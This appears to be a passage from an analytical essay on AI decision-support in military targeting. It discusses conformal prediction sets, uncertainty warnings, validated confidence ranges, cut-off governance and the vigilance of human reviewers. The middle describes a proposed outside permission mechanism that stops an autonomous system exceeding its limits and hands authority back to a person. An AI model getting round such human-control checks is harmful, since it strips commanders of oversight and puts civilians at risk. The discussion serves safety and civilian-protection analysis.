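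In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues came closer to wartime conditions by distorting images with blur, snow and frost. About 600 people took part. On the easier distorted images, people who saw one label and its score did best, labelling 89.6 per cent correctly, compared with 79.5 per cent for those who saw a conformal set. The table shows the results for the harder distorted images.

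| Hard distorted images | No AI | One label and score | Ten labels and scores | Conformal set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller sets (about 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets (about 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In both rows, people who saw a single label with a score did worse than people with no AI. The conformal sets did not lower performance, but the larger ones did not improve it either. Targeting software might choose among only a few labels, so its sets would be much shorter and easier to use.

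*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes research suggesting that experts do better when they may choose only from the set of answers a system offers. This restriction would be dangerous in targeting, because the correct answer might be something the designers never included, such as a wedding party.

A safer rule would treat any set with both a military and a civilian label as unresolved, so that nobody could approve a strike without further intelligence. This would fit the legal presumption of civilian status. But abstention and sets with many labels help only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. The overconfident Air Force system described earlier would rarely have abstained.

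### Warnings and validated ranges

In their general design guidance, *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, Zhao and Xu (2025) say that systems must tell users when a prediction is uncertain or based on incomplete data. For a stale targeting record like the one behind the Minab strike, the most useful warning may simply be the date when somebody last checked the site.

Warnings for unfamiliar cases are harder to build. Software can measure how far a new case is from its training data, but if a militant's brother is carrying his phone, the pattern may look completely familiar and trigger no warning. Frequent false alarms are also a problem. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records are out of date, and a detector flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Officers would see 1,140 warnings, only 160 of them correct, and might learn to click past them. The detector would miss the other 40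 outdated records.

In *Military AI*, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a score of 87 per cent is informative within the range of situations in which engineers validated the system but almost uninformative outside it, even though it looks the same on the screen. He proposes showing each score with its validated range and an indication of whether the current case falls inside it. Outside that range, or when confidence is too low for the stakes, the system's authority to act would automatically shrink and pass back to a person.

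Oktenli gives more detail in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. A mechanism outside the AI would check permission before each action, so that an enemy who manipulated the model's inputs could not make it exceed its limits. The system would pause on high-stakes actions and abort if no authorisation arrived in time. It could collect more sensor data on its own, but would need a person's explicit approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

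The proposal suits autonomous weapons better than decision-support systems, which have no formal authority to lose. With Lavender, a person already approved each name, reportedly after about 20 seconds. The proposal would make a difference there only if the system withheld the score and label for any case outside its range and sent the file for a full review. Somebody also has to define the range, and a commander short of targets could widen it as easily as they could lower a cut-off.

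Oktenli has not yet shown that the idea works in the field. His research proposal, *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, cites 13 simulations and proposes physical tests. It lists four provisional patents, so he may have a financial interest in the idea.

### Who may change the cut-off

Somebody still has to choose the cut-off with all these methods. RUSI warns that a low cut-off could produce "an effectively indiscriminate campaign against a population". The reported changes in Gaza suggest several rules that might keep a cut-off from drifting. No army appears to have published a test of these rules, so the case for them rests on reasoning and arithmetic.

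The person who sets the cut-off should not also be responsible for producing enough targets. Someone outside the targeting unit should have to approve any change to the cut-off, with a written record of the old and new levels, the reason, the expected number of mistakes and an expiry date. The record would at least show when the cut-off was changed because the unit had run out of targets. Changes to the definition of a militant need the same control, because they can also add people to the target list.

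Before anyone uses a new cut-off, analysts should check a random sample of the names it would add, because checking the whole list can hide a high error rate among them. In the earlier illustration of Lavender's list, added names with a precision of 70 per cent still left the whole list at 81 per cent, enough to pass an 80 per cent standard. A sample of 250 added names would reveal this, since its margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The checkers should have more time than the officers reviewing the list and should use evidence the software did not use. They should count anyone whose status they cannot establish as a mistake; otherwise the list will look more accurate than it is.

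Requiring corroboration helps only if the second source is independent, unlike the second reading of a phone intercept described earlier. Each file should therefore show where every piece of evidence came from, and the second analyst should not see the score.

### Testing vigilance and limiting the pace

To measure whether officers are still checking, supervisors can plant files with known answers among the real ones. Airport security similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans. In targeting, the planted files would describe invented people who look like militants at first but whom a proper review would clear. Supervisors would know the right answer for each of these files, which they often don't for real strikes.

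Judging one officer takes many planted files. If an officer wrongly approves four out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. Results for a whole unit would be more precise and would quickly show whether checking had become a formality. The test would only measure errors that its designers had thought of. The software would also have to block every planted file from going further, so that an invented target could never lead to a real strike.

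A limit on approvals per hour would address haste more directly. At two an hour, an officer would have 30 minutes for each file, and a commander couldn't meet a higher quota by telling the same staff to work faster. An officer could still approve a file in 20 seconds and wait for the next one, so the limit works best with planted files.

### The cost in time

These rules would slow targeting down. Reviewing 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each would take about 63 officers an eight-hour shift. That is a large team, but small for a major air campaign, and staff can review many fixed targets before a war starts. The rules would be much harder to follow when troops are under fire. An exception for immediate threats makes sense as long as officers record each use and someone outside the unit reviews it. Without those checks, the exception could become the normal procedure.

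Delay can also let a militant escape and kill someone. The decision rule already accounts for this, since the value of a correct strike includes the deaths it prevents. A commander who prefers a faster, less accurate process should be able to state how many mistaken killings they would accept for the added speed. Oktenli argues that commanders will be able to use fast systems with confidence only if they can limit what those systems do. This is plausible for a weapon that acts alone, but it gives no reason for limits to a commander who already trusts the software and wants a longer list.

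### Whether better scores increase deference

Officers who know that engineers have carefully calibrated a score may check it less, which would be reasonable while the calibration held. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the stated guarantee implied they should, but they would probably have done the same if the guarantee had stopped being true. Officers trained to trust a score of 90 might likewise keep approving files scored 90 out of habit after the war had made the score unreliable.

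People may also fail to learn caution from well-calibrated scores. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time. One group saw its original confidence scores, which were too low for its accuracy. A second saw well-calibrated scores, which were often close to certain, and a third saw only its labels. When they later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, so the low scores had mainly made people less sure of themselves.

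The experiment suggests that the scores that describe a machine most accurately may not be the best ones for training its users. It did not measure deference, however, because the AI was absent from the final test. A military could use cautious scores in training and calibrated ones in operations. Deliberately understating scores in operations would be riskier, because officers who found out might add the missing points back, and nobody would then know what certainty a displayed 80 represented.
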